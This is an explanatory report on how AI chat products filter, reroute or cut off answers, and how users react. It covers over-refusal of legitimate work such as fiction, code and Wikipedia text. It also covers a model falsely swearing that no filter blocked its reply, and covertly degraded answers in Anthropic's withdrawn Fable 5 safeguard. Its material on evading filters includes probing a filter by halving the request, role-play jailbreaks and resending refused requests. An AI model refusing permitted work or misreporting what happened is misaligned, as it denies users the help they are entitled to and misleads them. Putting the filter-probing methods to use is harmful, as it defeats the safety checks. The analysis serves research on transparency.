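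No comparable rate exists for fiction writers. The evidence is mostly complaints, such as those about Google AI Studio, and the people who post them aren't a representative sample. But there is reason to expect more false positives in fiction. Role-play was one of the most successful jailbreak methods in Anthropic's 2025 public trial. In its instructions to its classifiers, the company warned of harmful requests hidden in "fictional roleplay" and said to err on the side of caution with suspicious text. A thriller writer's request for a convincing villain may therefore look much like a jailbreak attempt.

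### Measuring refusals from outside

Companies can change a filter at any time, and users who notice a difference can't easily tell whether the filter, the model or their own questions changed. Dai, Lurie and colleagues addressed this in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) by repeatedly asking the same questions. Their system, AI Watchman, uses 3,121 Wikipedia passages on 421 social and political topics, in English and in Chinese translation. Every two weeks, it asks OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and a DeepSeek model to repeat the passages, and records which ones they refuse. It also runs the passages through OpenAI's moderation classifier.

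Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9% across systems. Wikipedia articles are public reference material, so most people would probably call nearly all of these refusals false positives. As the researchers expected, GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, in line with OpenAI's stated policy, and DeepSeek often refused topics that are sensitive in China.

They also detected unannounced changes. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing much more text about Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who send abortion drugs by mail. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't show why the refusals changed or whether OpenAI intended the changes.

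AI Watchman measures refusals in general, including those the model writes itself, and doesn't isolate answers that a filter stopped midstream. It also connects through the programming interfaces that developers use, so it may miss a filter that exists only in a company's chat app. Repeating an encyclopedia article is also an unusual request, and a model might refuse to copy a passage but still discuss its subject. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often real users get refused. They are much better at showing change over time, because each round uses the same passages.

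## Are users told that a filter acted, and why?

Most of the products described so far show a notice when a filter acts. Few name the subject that triggered the filter, and none shows the user the passage that triggered it. On two occasions in 2026, people using leading models could get weaker answers without any notice.

### How much a notice gives away

A company can disclose nothing, show a generic notice, name a content category, or point to the passage that triggered the filter. Users who see nothing may assume a weakened answer is the best the model can do. With a generic notice, they at least know the connection didn't drop. A category gives them some idea of what to reword, and the exact passage would let them fix it or argue that the filter was wrong.

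DeepSeek's "Let's talk about something else" changes the subject without mentioning a filter. Google AI Studio's "Content blocked" is generic, as is a message from Cursor, a code editor that offers Claude. In the forum thread *We are unable to complete this request because it was blocked*, Cursor's notice cites "Anthropic's Usage Policy" and gives a request number, but doesn't say what subject led to the block. One person who replied could only guess at the cause, recalling someone whose game used words such as "explode" and "destroy".

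OpenAI's notices have become less specific. An older one, "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk", named cybersecurity, and a similar one named biology. The newer wording, which OpenAI described in June 2026, is just "This content can't be shown". Even a warning that names a subject may not explain what triggered it. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer of ordinary business software complained that a warning didn't identify the prompt that caused it, the part of the policy that applied, or what to avoid in future.

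Claude users may never see the category that Anthropic sends to developers, but a help page for Anthropic's own apps lists the subjects that can cause a switch.

A user who knows what subject a filter covers can still misidentify what triggered it. The filters on Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* warned that encoded data could also set them off, including git commit hashes, the strings of letters and digits that identify versions of a program. A programmer who triggered a filter by pasting in a hash would not find the cause by searching the conversation for material about weapons.

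Microsoft comes closest to identifying the passage, as in the "Hey Jude" example, but it sends its signal to the developer's software, so the user may never see it.

| What the user learns | Example | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Fable 5's original safeguard on AI development | Whether anything happened |
| Something was blocked | "Content blocked" in Google AI Studio | The subject and the cause |
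| The subject | OpenAI's older cybersecurity warning | Which words caused it |
| The passage | Microsoft's signal, if the developer displays it | Whether the filter was right |

It is hard to show users which passage triggered a filter, because the word at which the filter's score crosses the threshold may only be the last of many that raised it. Highlighting that word could mislead the user. Highlighting the right passage would help an attacker just as much as an honest user.

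### Codex users find another model in their logs

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, was the first that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. On 5 February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) told developers that automated monitors would look for suspicious activity and that people doing security work "may be impacted by these mitigations". The announcement did not mention that a different model might answer their requests.

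A week later, a paying user noticed that Codex had become much slower during the afternoon and that its answers felt different. The user turned on detailed logging and found a completed response whose model was listed as "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11". The log line appeared on the discussion site Hacker News under the title *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). The user later reported that the rerouting had returned, even though they had verified their identity through OpenAI's programme for security work.

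In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user quoted a statement, apparently from OpenAI, saying the company planned "to add notifications in all of our Codex surfaces" so that people would know when these checks had rerouted them. A commenter on a Hacker News post by usefulposter wrote that a bug had flagged some users wrongly and that OpenAI seemed to have fixed it. A bug could explain why harmless users were rerouted, but not why they got no notice. The quoted statement suggests that OpenAI started rerouting users before the notices were ready.

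By April, both an in-product notice and the logs showed the rerouting, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026). Repeated flags could send every request from an account to GPT-5.2. One banner mentioned possible cybersecurity risk and warned that responses "may take longer", which would lead a user to expect a delay rather than a weaker model. Vaughan gives a short command that prints the name of the answering model. He also notes that companies required to keep records may find that their sessions ran on a model they didn't choose.

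OpenAI later let some GPT-5.6 users retry with a weaker model during an extra check, and it promised that Codex would not "silently switch models through this control". The promise covers only that retry option.

### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

The Codex users could discover the switch because a different model's name appeared in their logs. In June 2026, Anthropic launched a safeguard that would not have given users even that clue.

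Anthropic disclosed this in the 319-page system card it published with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation would visibly fall back to another model. Fable would still answer requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models, but less effectively. Anthropic's examples were the software that prepares and runs the first stage of training, the infrastructure for training across many computers, and the design of AI chips. According to the original wording, which Willison preserved, the safeguards for these requests "will not be visible to the user".

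The system card listed three possible methods. Anthropic could modify the prompt, so the model received different instructions from those the user sent. It could use steering vectors, which add fixed numbers to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights to change the model's behaviour. With all three, the answer would still come from Fable. According to the passage thezvi quoted, Anthropic expected little other change in behaviour and wrote that Claude would "still respond helpfully".

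Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit would also restrain people willing to break those terms.

Accounts differ on what the hidden safeguard covered. WinBuzzer reported that it altered answers in suspected cases of distillation, but the original system card lists distillation among the visible fallbacks. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested that it would affect people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic described a much narrower target, but outsiders couldn't check this because a researcher whose work fell just inside the boundary would have seen no notice.

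Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the paragraph was on page 13 and that readers found it within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected objections from open-model researchers, policy experts and former employees. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that hidden degradation "could silently damage all sorts of work, including some of my own".

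Some critics objected to the restriction itself, whether or not users could see it. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried. He argued that the frontier would still advance, but with more power in one company's hands. By contrast, thezvi thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep competitors from using Fable to build frontier models, and that its serious mistake was hiding the intervention.

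Anthropic reversed the decision within about two days. It apologised and told WIRED, "We made the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would receive a reason. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the category.

On 11 June, Anthropic also replaced the description in the system card and noted in the changelog that an earlier version had existed. The restriction remains, and the API has a category for it, "frontier_llm", according to spokes-wiki's *Claude API — Refusals and Fallback*.

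### Hiding a safeguard from attackers hides it from everyone

Anthropic had a serious argument for secrecy. A visible safeguard gives an attacker feedback. If one sentence in a sixteen-sentence request sets off the filter, the attacker can send eight of the sentences, see whether the notice appears, and keep halving the group that contains the trigger. This finds the sentence in four attempts. With a hidden safeguard, every attempt produces an answer, and the attacker has to work out whether it is worse than it should be. If the answer is a plan for training a large model, checking it could mean running the training.

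Making a visible filter robust against this kind of probing takes time. Anthropic said that hidden safeguards could be "targeted more narrowly", which would let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. A narrower filter would less often interrupt users whose requests had nothing to do with the restricted subjects.

But honest users need the same feedback as the attacker. Someone who sees a block can reword the request, ask another model or report a mistake. A hidden safeguard removes these options, along with the evidence that would show whether false positives are as rare as the company believes.

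Secretly weakening some answers also casts doubt on those the safeguard never touched. Suppose a filter secretly weakens 10% of the answers an engineer gets about AI infrastructure, and half of the weakened answers are wrong, compared with 10% of the others. In every 100 answers, 5 weakened ones and 9 others are then wrong, so when the engineer finds an error, there is a 36% chance that the answer had been weakened. The engineer can't tell which errors are in weakened answers, so it is sensible to distrust every answer on the subject.

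Hidden safeguards make evaluation harder for the same reason. Visible fallbacks let testers score Fable 5 with and without Opus 4.8's answers. With a hidden safeguard, they would record a single lower score and attribute it to the model. Early prototypes of Anthropic's safeguard caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning, according to the revised system card. An outside tester who saw them would probably have concluded that the model was bad at the task.

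The secrecy may also have worked least well against the people Anthropic was most worried about. A rival laboratory has engineers who can run the suggested code, compare it with other models' answers and notice when something is wrong. A graduate student with a small computing budget is much less able to do that. Publishing the policy in the system card was better than concealing it entirely, and it made the objections possible. But users could learn from it only that some answers would be weakened, not which ones.

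### Why the model may deny that a filter acted

A user who suspects a hidden intervention may ask the chatbot about it. But if the filter's notice appears only on the user's screen, it isn't in the model's input, so the model's answer is only a guess.

In the Google AI Studio thread *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, a user described a screenshot in which they saw a contradiction between the filter and the model. The page showed "Content blocked", but the model wrote, "I swear, there are no blocks or filters on my end," and suggested a network or platform problem. The model had probably been asked to explain an interruption it had no record of, and it produced a plausible reason, since technical faults often cause text to stop.

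Models are unreliable even about their own names. In *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity*, a user of Google's Antigravity coding tool had selected Claude Opus, but the model said it was Sonnet 4. A reply explained that models often guess their identity from their training data unless the developer states it in the system instruction, the text supplied before the conversation. A Codex user who asked the model whether it was GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.2 could therefore have received a confident wrong answer, so the model name in the log was much better evidence.

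A model may also wrongly agree that a filter cut an answer short if the user insists that one did, when the answer had only reached its length limit. A steering vector, one of the methods Anthropic listed for Fable 5, leaves no text in the conversation for the model to read.

The developer can fix much of this by telling the model what happened. Anthropic does this for some product news. Instructions for Claude that Willison (2026) published in August describe the suspension of Fable 5 in June and state that Claude knows about it "only from this notice". A product could add a similar line after a block, stating that a filter had stopped the previous answer and naming the category. The model could then explain the block accurately, though it still couldn't identify which words triggered the filter unless the developer included them.

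### What explanations did on Reddit

Social platforms were removing users' posts long before chatbots began removing answers, and researchers have studied what happens when platforms explain the removals. The best-known work is on Reddit, where volunteer moderators and automated tools enforce each community's rules.

In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) used regression models on a sample of 32 million Reddit posts to examine how explanations for removals related to what the same users posted later. Users who received explanations had lower odds of a later removal. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, which matters for chat products because their notices are automated.

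The study was observational. Moderators chose when to explain a removal, and they may have done so more often for users who seemed willing to learn. So some of the difference could come from the users rather than the explanations.

In *Did You Suspect the Post Would Be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after they had a post removed. 18% agreed that the removal was appropriate, 37% did not understand the reason, and 29% expressed frustration. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again. This is also a correlation, and people who answer such a survey may feel more strongly than those who don't.

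Later work looked at users who see explanations of other people's removals. For *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2024), Jhaver, Rathi and Saha collected 85.5 million posts by 5.9 million users over 13 months from two large communities, r/AskReddit and r/science. Bystanders who had seen explanations went on to post and interact more than similar users who had not.

Private chats have no bystanders, so this last benefit mostly disappears. Public help pages and forum threads can partly replace it, but only for people who look for them.

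The finding about fewer removals is also hard to apply to chat. A Reddit user wrote the removed post and can learn to write the next one differently. In a chat, the model wrote the answer, and the user's question may have been harmless. Explaining why a list of Nobel laureates vanished wouldn't teach the user a better way to ask for one. An explanation is more useful when the user's own wording or an attached file set off the filter, since the user can change either.

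Even a drop in blocks after users received explanations would be ambiguous. On Reddit, fewer removals usually mean that someone has learned the rules. In a chat, fewer blocks could mean that a nurse had learned to give more context, or that an attacker had learned which words to disguise. A company would have to read the later requests to tell which had happened.

The survey's result about fairness is the most likely to apply to AI chats, because it depends less on who wrote the removed text. A person who loses half an answer without being told why is in much the same position as the 37% who didn't know why their post was removed. But the Reddit studies cover finished posts in public communities, not answers interrupted midstream, so they are more useful as a reason to test explanations in chats than as an estimate of how large the effect would be.

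## Does a blocked answer lower trust?

People are less satisfied with a chatbot that refuses them, and less willing to use it again. A filter that cuts an answer off midway probably has a similar effect, but the studies below examined refusals, missing text, delays or apologies. None interrupted an answer while someone was reading it, and few measured trust itself.

*Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) defines trust in a common way, as the attitude that a system will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you have something to lose. A block could damage only part of that trust. Someone who loses half a story to a filter has good reason to doubt that the chatbot will finish the next one, but no new reason to doubt its arithmetic.

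### Five ways to respond to the same question

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, recruited 480 people in the United States through the online study platform Prolific. Each person rated eight exchanges with a chatbot. The questions sounded harmless, such as a request for classic jokes, but each came with a motive for the participant to imagine. In one version of the jokes question, the participant was a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, while in another they wanted jokes to offend people with.

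The participant then saw one of five responses, which GPT-4o had written in advance. The chatbot answered fully, refused flatly, refused with a reason, or declined and offered something related instead (redirection). The fifth response, partial compliance, was a vague, general answer that did not admit to holding anything back. Participants rated each response on scales from 1 to 7, and the study's regression results imply these averages:

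| Response | Satisfaction | Would use again | Frustration | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.49 | 2.30 | 5.35 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 4.28 | 3.41 | 4.41 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 3.30 | 4.61 | 4.25 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 3.24 | 4.57 | 3.58 |
| Flat refusal | 2.07 | 2.51 | 5.15 | 2.72 |

Flat refusal scored worst on every measure. Compared with a full answer, partial compliance lowered scores less than half as much as flat refusal did. Giving a reason raised satisfaction only slightly but improved transparency considerably.

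Partial compliance scored slightly higher on transparency than a refusal with a reason, even though it was the only response that concealed its limits. Participants had no full answer to compare it with, so they probably didn't notice that anything was missing. Someone who needed the missing detail might find out later and feel misled, but a rating collected moments after the answer wouldn't reflect that.

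The type of response explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the chatbot's behaviour, while the user's motive explained 0.04%. Part of this gap may come from the method, since participants only imagined their motives and the researchers couldn't check that they stayed in role.

Zheng and colleagues also conclude that people with a harmful motive react worse to refusals, but their figures imply the opposite. Their analysis includes a separate term for whether the response suited the motive. In this design, the motive and the response together determine that term, so the coefficients mean little until they are added up. The totals put average satisfaction with a flat refusal at about 1.7 for people with a harmless motive and 2.4 for people with a harmful one. This makes sense, because people with a harmful motive can hardly be surprised by a refusal. It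 also suggests that false positives lower satisfaction more than correct blocks do.

### Refusals outside the laboratory

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people ask a question, see answers from two AI models, and choose the better one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, using a classifier to find the refusals. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of the time, and 4% when the other model gave an ordinary answer.

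Refusals on technical grounds, such as having no access to today's gold price, won 16% of the time. People may forgive a chatbot more easily for being unable to help than for being unwilling. But the two kinds of refusal also respond to different questions, and nobody can reasonably expect today's gold price from a model without live data.

If people do forgive technical failures more easily, companies have an incentive to make blocks look like server errors. Some of the blocks described earlier already look like this, and they might annoy users less than an honest notice would.

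Pasch also ran the refused questions through OpenAI's moderation classifier, which flagged only 30% of them. Ethical refusals won 11% of comparisons when the classifier had flagged the question and 7% when it hadn't. Users were therefore a little more tolerant of refusals with an obvious justification, which is consistent with the totals from Zheng and colleagues.

Chatbot Arena voters compare two answers side by side, but most chatbot users see only one answer, and their main alternative is to leave. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated how often a refusal makes users leave.

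Simply comparing refused and answered conversations would be misleading, because people who make risky requests often leave early whatever the chatbot does. For one model, Koala-13B, the simple comparison suggested that refusals made users 21 percentage points less likely to send another message. Adjusting for the content of the requests reduced the drop to 3 points, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

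Models generate text partly at random, so the same model may refuse one person's request and answer a nearly identical one from someone else. Kireyev's method relies on this randomness. If chance decides who gets refused, the refusal probably caused any difference in what the two people do next. The method works only if nothing else about the requests affects both the refusal and the user's next step.

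The study covers 13 combinations of a model and a set of conversations with enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message, and in the other six it had no clear effect. The largest drop, 17.4 points, was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. For GPT-4o, the drop was 7.6 points in ordinary traffic but only 2.9 in a sample with a larger share of risky requests, so the effect of a refusal depends on the users as well as the model.

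Whether a user sends another message is only loosely related to trust. A user may leave because the refusal settled the matter, and one who has lost all patience and is arguing with the chatbot still counts as engaged.

### The wording of a refusal, and of a notice

Longer refusals seem to do less damage. In Pasch's data, ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer had a 9-point higher win rate, and wording closer to the user's question was associated with a 1.6-point increase. Kireyev found that continued use of a GPT-4 Turbo model from late 2023 was 16.6 points lower after terse refusals and 9.6 points lower after long ones. But neither study randomized the wording. A model may write longer refusals when it partly answers the question, and users may be responding to the partial answer.

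Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, compared different wordings of a refusal, with about 105 participants by Kireyev's count. The chatbot either denied a request briefly, gave a reason, steered towards a related topic, or stressed that the request was inappropriate. One study dealt with technical limits and another with restrictions set by policy. Participants found the brief denial the most frustrating and the least useful, and they generally liked the steering. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' research were less enthusiastic about redirection, which did no better than giving a reason, but the bare refusal came last there too.

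A filter's notice is usually about as bare as a refusal can be. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) attributes error messages and canned replies to moderation rules outside the model. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. In 2% of cases, a safety filter returned an error instead of an answer, which they call "a maximally bare refusal".

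A short notice like "Content blocked" is unhelpful, but it has the advantage of not calling the user's request unethical. Li and colleagues found that most of the models justified their refusals on ethical grounds, which puts the blame on the user. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, similarly found that chatbots open their refusals with an apology and then raise the moral stakes. Users were not asked how they felt about this in either study.

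Some people prefer a recognisable notice to a gentle one. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of the 53. One user came to prefer blunt refusals because "they're easy to identify". She said softer ones blended into the supportive voice she relied on, which made it hard to tell what was going on. She also liked a message in which the companion app Replika apologises that it is still learning how to talk about a topic.

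The refusals in these interviews are closer to midstream interruptions than those in the experiments, because they came in the middle of long, personal conversations. Users described an attentive partner suddenly turning impersonal. One felt "kind of betrayed" despite knowing that a safety protocol was the cause. Another felt that he was losing a friend but later decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him to get help, so a first reaction may not last.

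The survey ratings were more moderate than what people said in the interviews. Participants read scenarios involving refusals and rated the effect of each refusal from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users' ratings averaged 3.64 and professionals' 4.07, both close to the midpoint of 4. The scenarios came from news reports and Reddit, where bad experiences are overrepresented, and only 13 of the users had experienced such a refusal themselves.

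### Missing text, slow answers and apologies

Do and Geyer tested whether people trust an AI system more when it hides the doubtful parts of an answer. Their 148 participants were colleagues at IBM. Each read four AI-written biographies of little-known people, in which 43% of the facts were wrong on average. Depending on their group, participants saw the original text or a version with the wrong parts highlighted, the correct parts highlighted, the wrong parts replaced by "[..]", or the wrong parts made vague.

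On a 5-point scale, trust averaged 3.22 for the original text and 3.23 when the errors were highlighted. It rose to 3.87 both when the errors were removed and when they were made vague. Participants didn't rate the text with gaps as significantly less complete or coherent.

This increase in trust may not extend to filters that erase harmless answers. In this study, removing text turned a biography full of mistakes into an accurate one, and participants could check it against Wikipedia. They may have trusted it more because it was better, whereas erasing a harmless answer makes it worse. Participants also never saw the removed text, but someone whose answer disappears from the screen has already read some of it.

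Most of the six people Do and Geyer interviewed while designing the study wanted a small mark wherever text was missing, partly because the sentences on either side might no longer fit together. None of the big chat products described earlier marks gaps this way.

Some products hold text back or pause for an extra check, so the user waits instead of losing text. *Explaining the Wait* (Zhang, Tsiakas and Schneegass, 2024) tested whether an explanation makes a chatbot's response time more acceptable. The 194 participants used a chatbot that replied either almost instantly or after a delay that grew with the length of the answer. Some also saw a sentence justifying the speed. The justification increased trust in the instant chatbot but not in the slower one.

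This weakly supports notices such as OpenAI's warning to Codex users that extra safety checks could take time. The delays in the experiment were ordinary waits before an answer, and the sentence explained how the chatbot produced its replies. A notice about a safety check also implies that something about the user's request looked suspicious, which could reassure some people and offend others.

After a false positive, a company might apologise. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake, apologised and corrected itself. Each apology was a plain "I'm sorry", an explanation of the cause, or sympathy for the harm done, and participants chose between them in pairs. They generally preferred the explanation, but they preferred sympathy when the chatbot had shown gender bias and had no clear preference when it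 had invented a source.

Every apology in that study came with a successful correction. A filter's notice normally comes without one, so the nearest equivalent would be a product that apologises for wrongly blocking an answer and then restores it. The participants were also watching a fictional user called Alice and had lost nothing themselves. Their choices show which apology people prefer, but not whether any of the three restores trust.

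### Safe completion, and why a filter can't do it

The ratings for partial compliance suggest that people much prefer part of an answer to none. Models rarely give partial answers without special training. Zheng and colleagues found that the nine models they tested used partial compliance less than other kinds of refusal. Reward models, which score answers during training, often ranked it last, so training may be pushing models away from the kind of refusal users dislike least.

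Safe completion is a training method that aims to change this. The developer rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within the safety rules, instead of teaching it to sort requests into ones to answer and ones to refuse. Li and colleagues describe the result as an answer that addresses the user's underlying need without the harmful details. If someone asks which household chemicals are dangerous together, the model can name the combinations, describe the symptoms of exposure and explain what to do, while leaving out quantities and methods. Unlike with partial compliance in the experiment, the model can also tell the user what it has left out.

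OpenAI used this method for GPT-5 in 2025 and reported that the model became more helpful and safer, especially on questions with both legitimate and harmful uses. It also reported that the remaining failures were less severe. The results cover the quality of the answers, not whether users trusted the model more.

A filter that can only stop text can't produce a safe completion, because it can't write a different ending. The user gets only the part that came first, which may not be the useful part. If an answer about household chemicals starts with a list of products and ends with first aid, stopping it halfway removes the first aid.

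A model can write its answer to fit what it leaves out, but a filter can only react to an answer written without accounting for the filter. Falling back to a second model can narrow this gap, but if the switch happens midstream, the second model still has to continue an opening that the first model wrote for a different answer.

### What changes when the answer has already begun

Refusal studies are the best available evidence on how people react to blocked answers, but watching an answer stop partway is different from never getting one. Some differences should make the reaction worse, and others should soften it.

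When an answer is truncated, the user keeps part of it, and the ratings for partial compliance suggest that this is better than a refusal. An answer that loses only its last sentence may be almost as good as a complete one. When an answer is retracted, the user ends up with no more than a refusal would have given them, after spending time waiting and reading. People may resent losing an answer more than never getting one, but if it vanishes soon after it appears, they may hardly know what it contained.

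The opening of an answer also raises expectations. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, how well a response matched participants' expectations was the best predictor of their satisfaction. That link is probably inflated, since participants gave both ratings almost at the same time. Still, a user who has read three good paragraphs has good reason to expect a fourth. A refusal at the start disappoints users before they have invested much in the answer.

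When a filter cuts off a response, the product also appears to reverse its decision, treating the request first as acceptable and then as forbidden, although the user has done nothing in between. The chatbot will look erratic to someone who doesn't know about filters. Someone who does know may blame the filter and think no less of the model, since the partial response shows that the model could answer. That user could lose trust in the company but still trust the model.

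Retracting text may affect whether readers believe it. Some will assume the system caught a mistake, while others will assume the text was true and somebody wanted to hide it. The second conclusion seems more natural when a list of Nobel laureates disappears as it reaches a dissident's name.

Finally, an interruption is easier to mistake for a fault. Pasch found that users punished technical refusals less than ethical ones, so this mistake might protect the company's reputation for fairness. But it would hurt its reputation for reliability, particularly if the apparent fault recurs whenever the user mentions the same subject.

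Retraction seems likely to lower trust more than an immediate refusal does, at least among people with harmless requests who have read much of the answer. Late truncation may well lower it less than a refusal does. Both predictions rest on studies in which no participant had an answer retracted or cut off.

### An experiment that would separate these effects

A simple comparison of interrupted and complete answers would mix up all of these differences. To separate them, researchers could give people a series of harmless tasks with a chatbot, pay a bonus for correct results so that something is at stake, and interfere with only one task. Each participant would be randomly assigned to one of six conditions:

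| Condition | What the participant sees in that task |
|---|---|
| Complete answer | A full answer of about 250 words |
| Immediate notice | A notice that the system has blocked the answer |
| Delayed notice | A loading sign for 30 seconds, then the same notice |
| Truncation | Text for 30 seconds, which stays on the screen, then the same notice |
| Retraction | Text for 30 seconds, which disappears, then the same notice |
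| Short answer | The information from the truncated text, with a proper ending and no notice |

The text should appear at reading speed, about 125 words in 30 seconds, so that participants have read most of what they lose.

Retraction and the delayed notice take the same time and leave the same empty screen, so any difference in trust between them comes from having seen the text. Comparing retraction with truncation isolates the effect of taking the text away. Truncation and the short answer give the same information, so a difference between those two would come from the interruption and its notice.

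Participants would fill in a trust questionnaire before the tasks and again after the block, but their behaviour in the remaining tasks would be more informative. Some of the chatbot's later answers should contain errors, so the researchers can see whether people check its sources more often and whether they start rejecting correct answers too. Participants should also be able to switch to another chatbot at a small cost. At the end, the researchers would ask participants what they thought had caused the interruption, then tell them it was staged.

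This needs a fairly large study. Suppose individual trust scores on a 5-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.9, towards the upper end of what Do and Geyer found. For an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-point difference between two conditions, researchers need about 140 people in each, or roughly 850 across all conditions. Correcting for the three planned comparisons raises the number per condition to about 190. With groups of 30, about the size Do and Geyer used, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 0.65 points or more.

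Companies could adapt Kireyev's method to estimate the effect of interruptions without staging any. Because a model words its answers differently each time, an output filter may stop one person's answer and pass another's to almost the same question. Companies could then compare what those two people do next. This wouldn't work for an input filter, which normally gives identical requests identical scores, so chance doesn't affect who gets blocked.

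A company could also compare users whose answers scored just above and just below its filter's threshold. If the filter acts at 0.5, an answer that peaks at 0.51 is probably much like one that peaks at 0.49, but only the first gets cut off. The company would have to let the model finish each stopped answer out of the user's sight, because an answer stopped at 0.51 might have gone on to reach 0.9. It would then include only answers whose peak scores, when complete, were close to the threshold. The result would apply to borderline answers, which are also the ones a company could release by raising the threshold slightly.

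## What do users do after a block?

Most people who get a refusal don't send another message in that conversation, and those who do usually ask for the same thing again. The best evidence comes from logs of real conversations, which cover refusals in general, not answers that a filter cut off midstream.

### Leaving or asking again

Kireyev's main analysis covers about 22,200 conversations in which a model refused the user's first request. The user sent another message in 3,046 of them, or about 14%. Many users also leave after an ordinary answer. In the largest group of conversations, which used a GPT-4 Turbo model, users wrote again after 36% to 41% of answered requests.

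An AI model sorted the follow-up messages by what the user was trying to do. These are the results without blank messages:

| The user's next message | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rewords the request | 58.3% | 82.8% |
| Tries to break through the model's limits | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Starts a new topic | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Complains | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Thanks, small talk or something else | 4.3% | 1.9% |

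People also repeat or refine requests when an answer is nearly right, so the first row is hard to interpret. The clearest differences are in attempts to break through, which were three times as common after a refusal, and complaints, which were eight times as common. Refusals may not have caused the whole difference, because people who make risky requests may be more inclined to do both anyway.

Some of the people who left after a refusal in Kireyev's data had probably opened a new chat rather than given up. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) studied 275,635 requests for stories in WildChat and grouped similar ones to trace how users revised them. About 94% of the revised requests were in a different conversation from the version they built on.

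Many users resend a request without changing it. Among sensitive story requests, 17% of prompts that followed a refusal repeated the same text within two hours, compared with 8% of those that followed other responses. For the average user, about 36% of these resends avoided a second refusal. A resend can also get past an output filter because the model may word its answer differently the second time.

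Sometimes the software resends the request automatically. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code does this once if an output filter stops a response before the model has finished its reasoning or started any text. If the filter stops the second response too, the user sees "Output blocked by content filtering policy". The documentation lists no such retry once text has started to appear. If the connection fails at that stage, Claude Code doesn't resend the request because doing so could run the same tools twice.

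Logs can't show who gave up, since a person who stops writing may be satisfied, annoyed or using another product. *MonitrLLM* (2026), which collects people's accounts of their chatbot conversations, quotes a participant who stopped after a long coding session because it was "too much work to continue troubleshooting". Another "just resorted to simple tasks" that ChatGPT could do well. Both were reacting to poor answers, not to filters, but a block could have the same effect.

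### Saving text and changing models

After Google AI Studio began erasing answers that a filter had interrupted, some users reported recording their screens to save the text. One user, who had lost a superhero scene, found it inconvenient to keep "catching posts using recording".

After AI Studio blocked the model's reply in a quiet scene at a camp, another user in *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?* wrote the reply by hand and hoped the model would continue from there. AI Studio blocked the next reply as well. These posts are good evidence that people use such workarounds, but they don't show how many do.

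Programmers more often report changing models. In *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, a thread on Cursor's forum, someone apparently replying for Cursor blamed Anthropic's filters for many false positives on legitimate code and suggested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. In *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, a developer wanted to go back to Opus 4.6, which had worked on the same project for weeks, but couldn't select it.

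Some users change nothing. A Cursor user in *Latest upgrade / Request blocked by Anthropic / Linux 3.4.20* was advised to try another model and adjust the prompt, but was reluctant to "burn time or brain cells" on a workflow that had been fine. The notice hadn't identified the cause, and most of the work still seemed to go through.

### Repair and evasion

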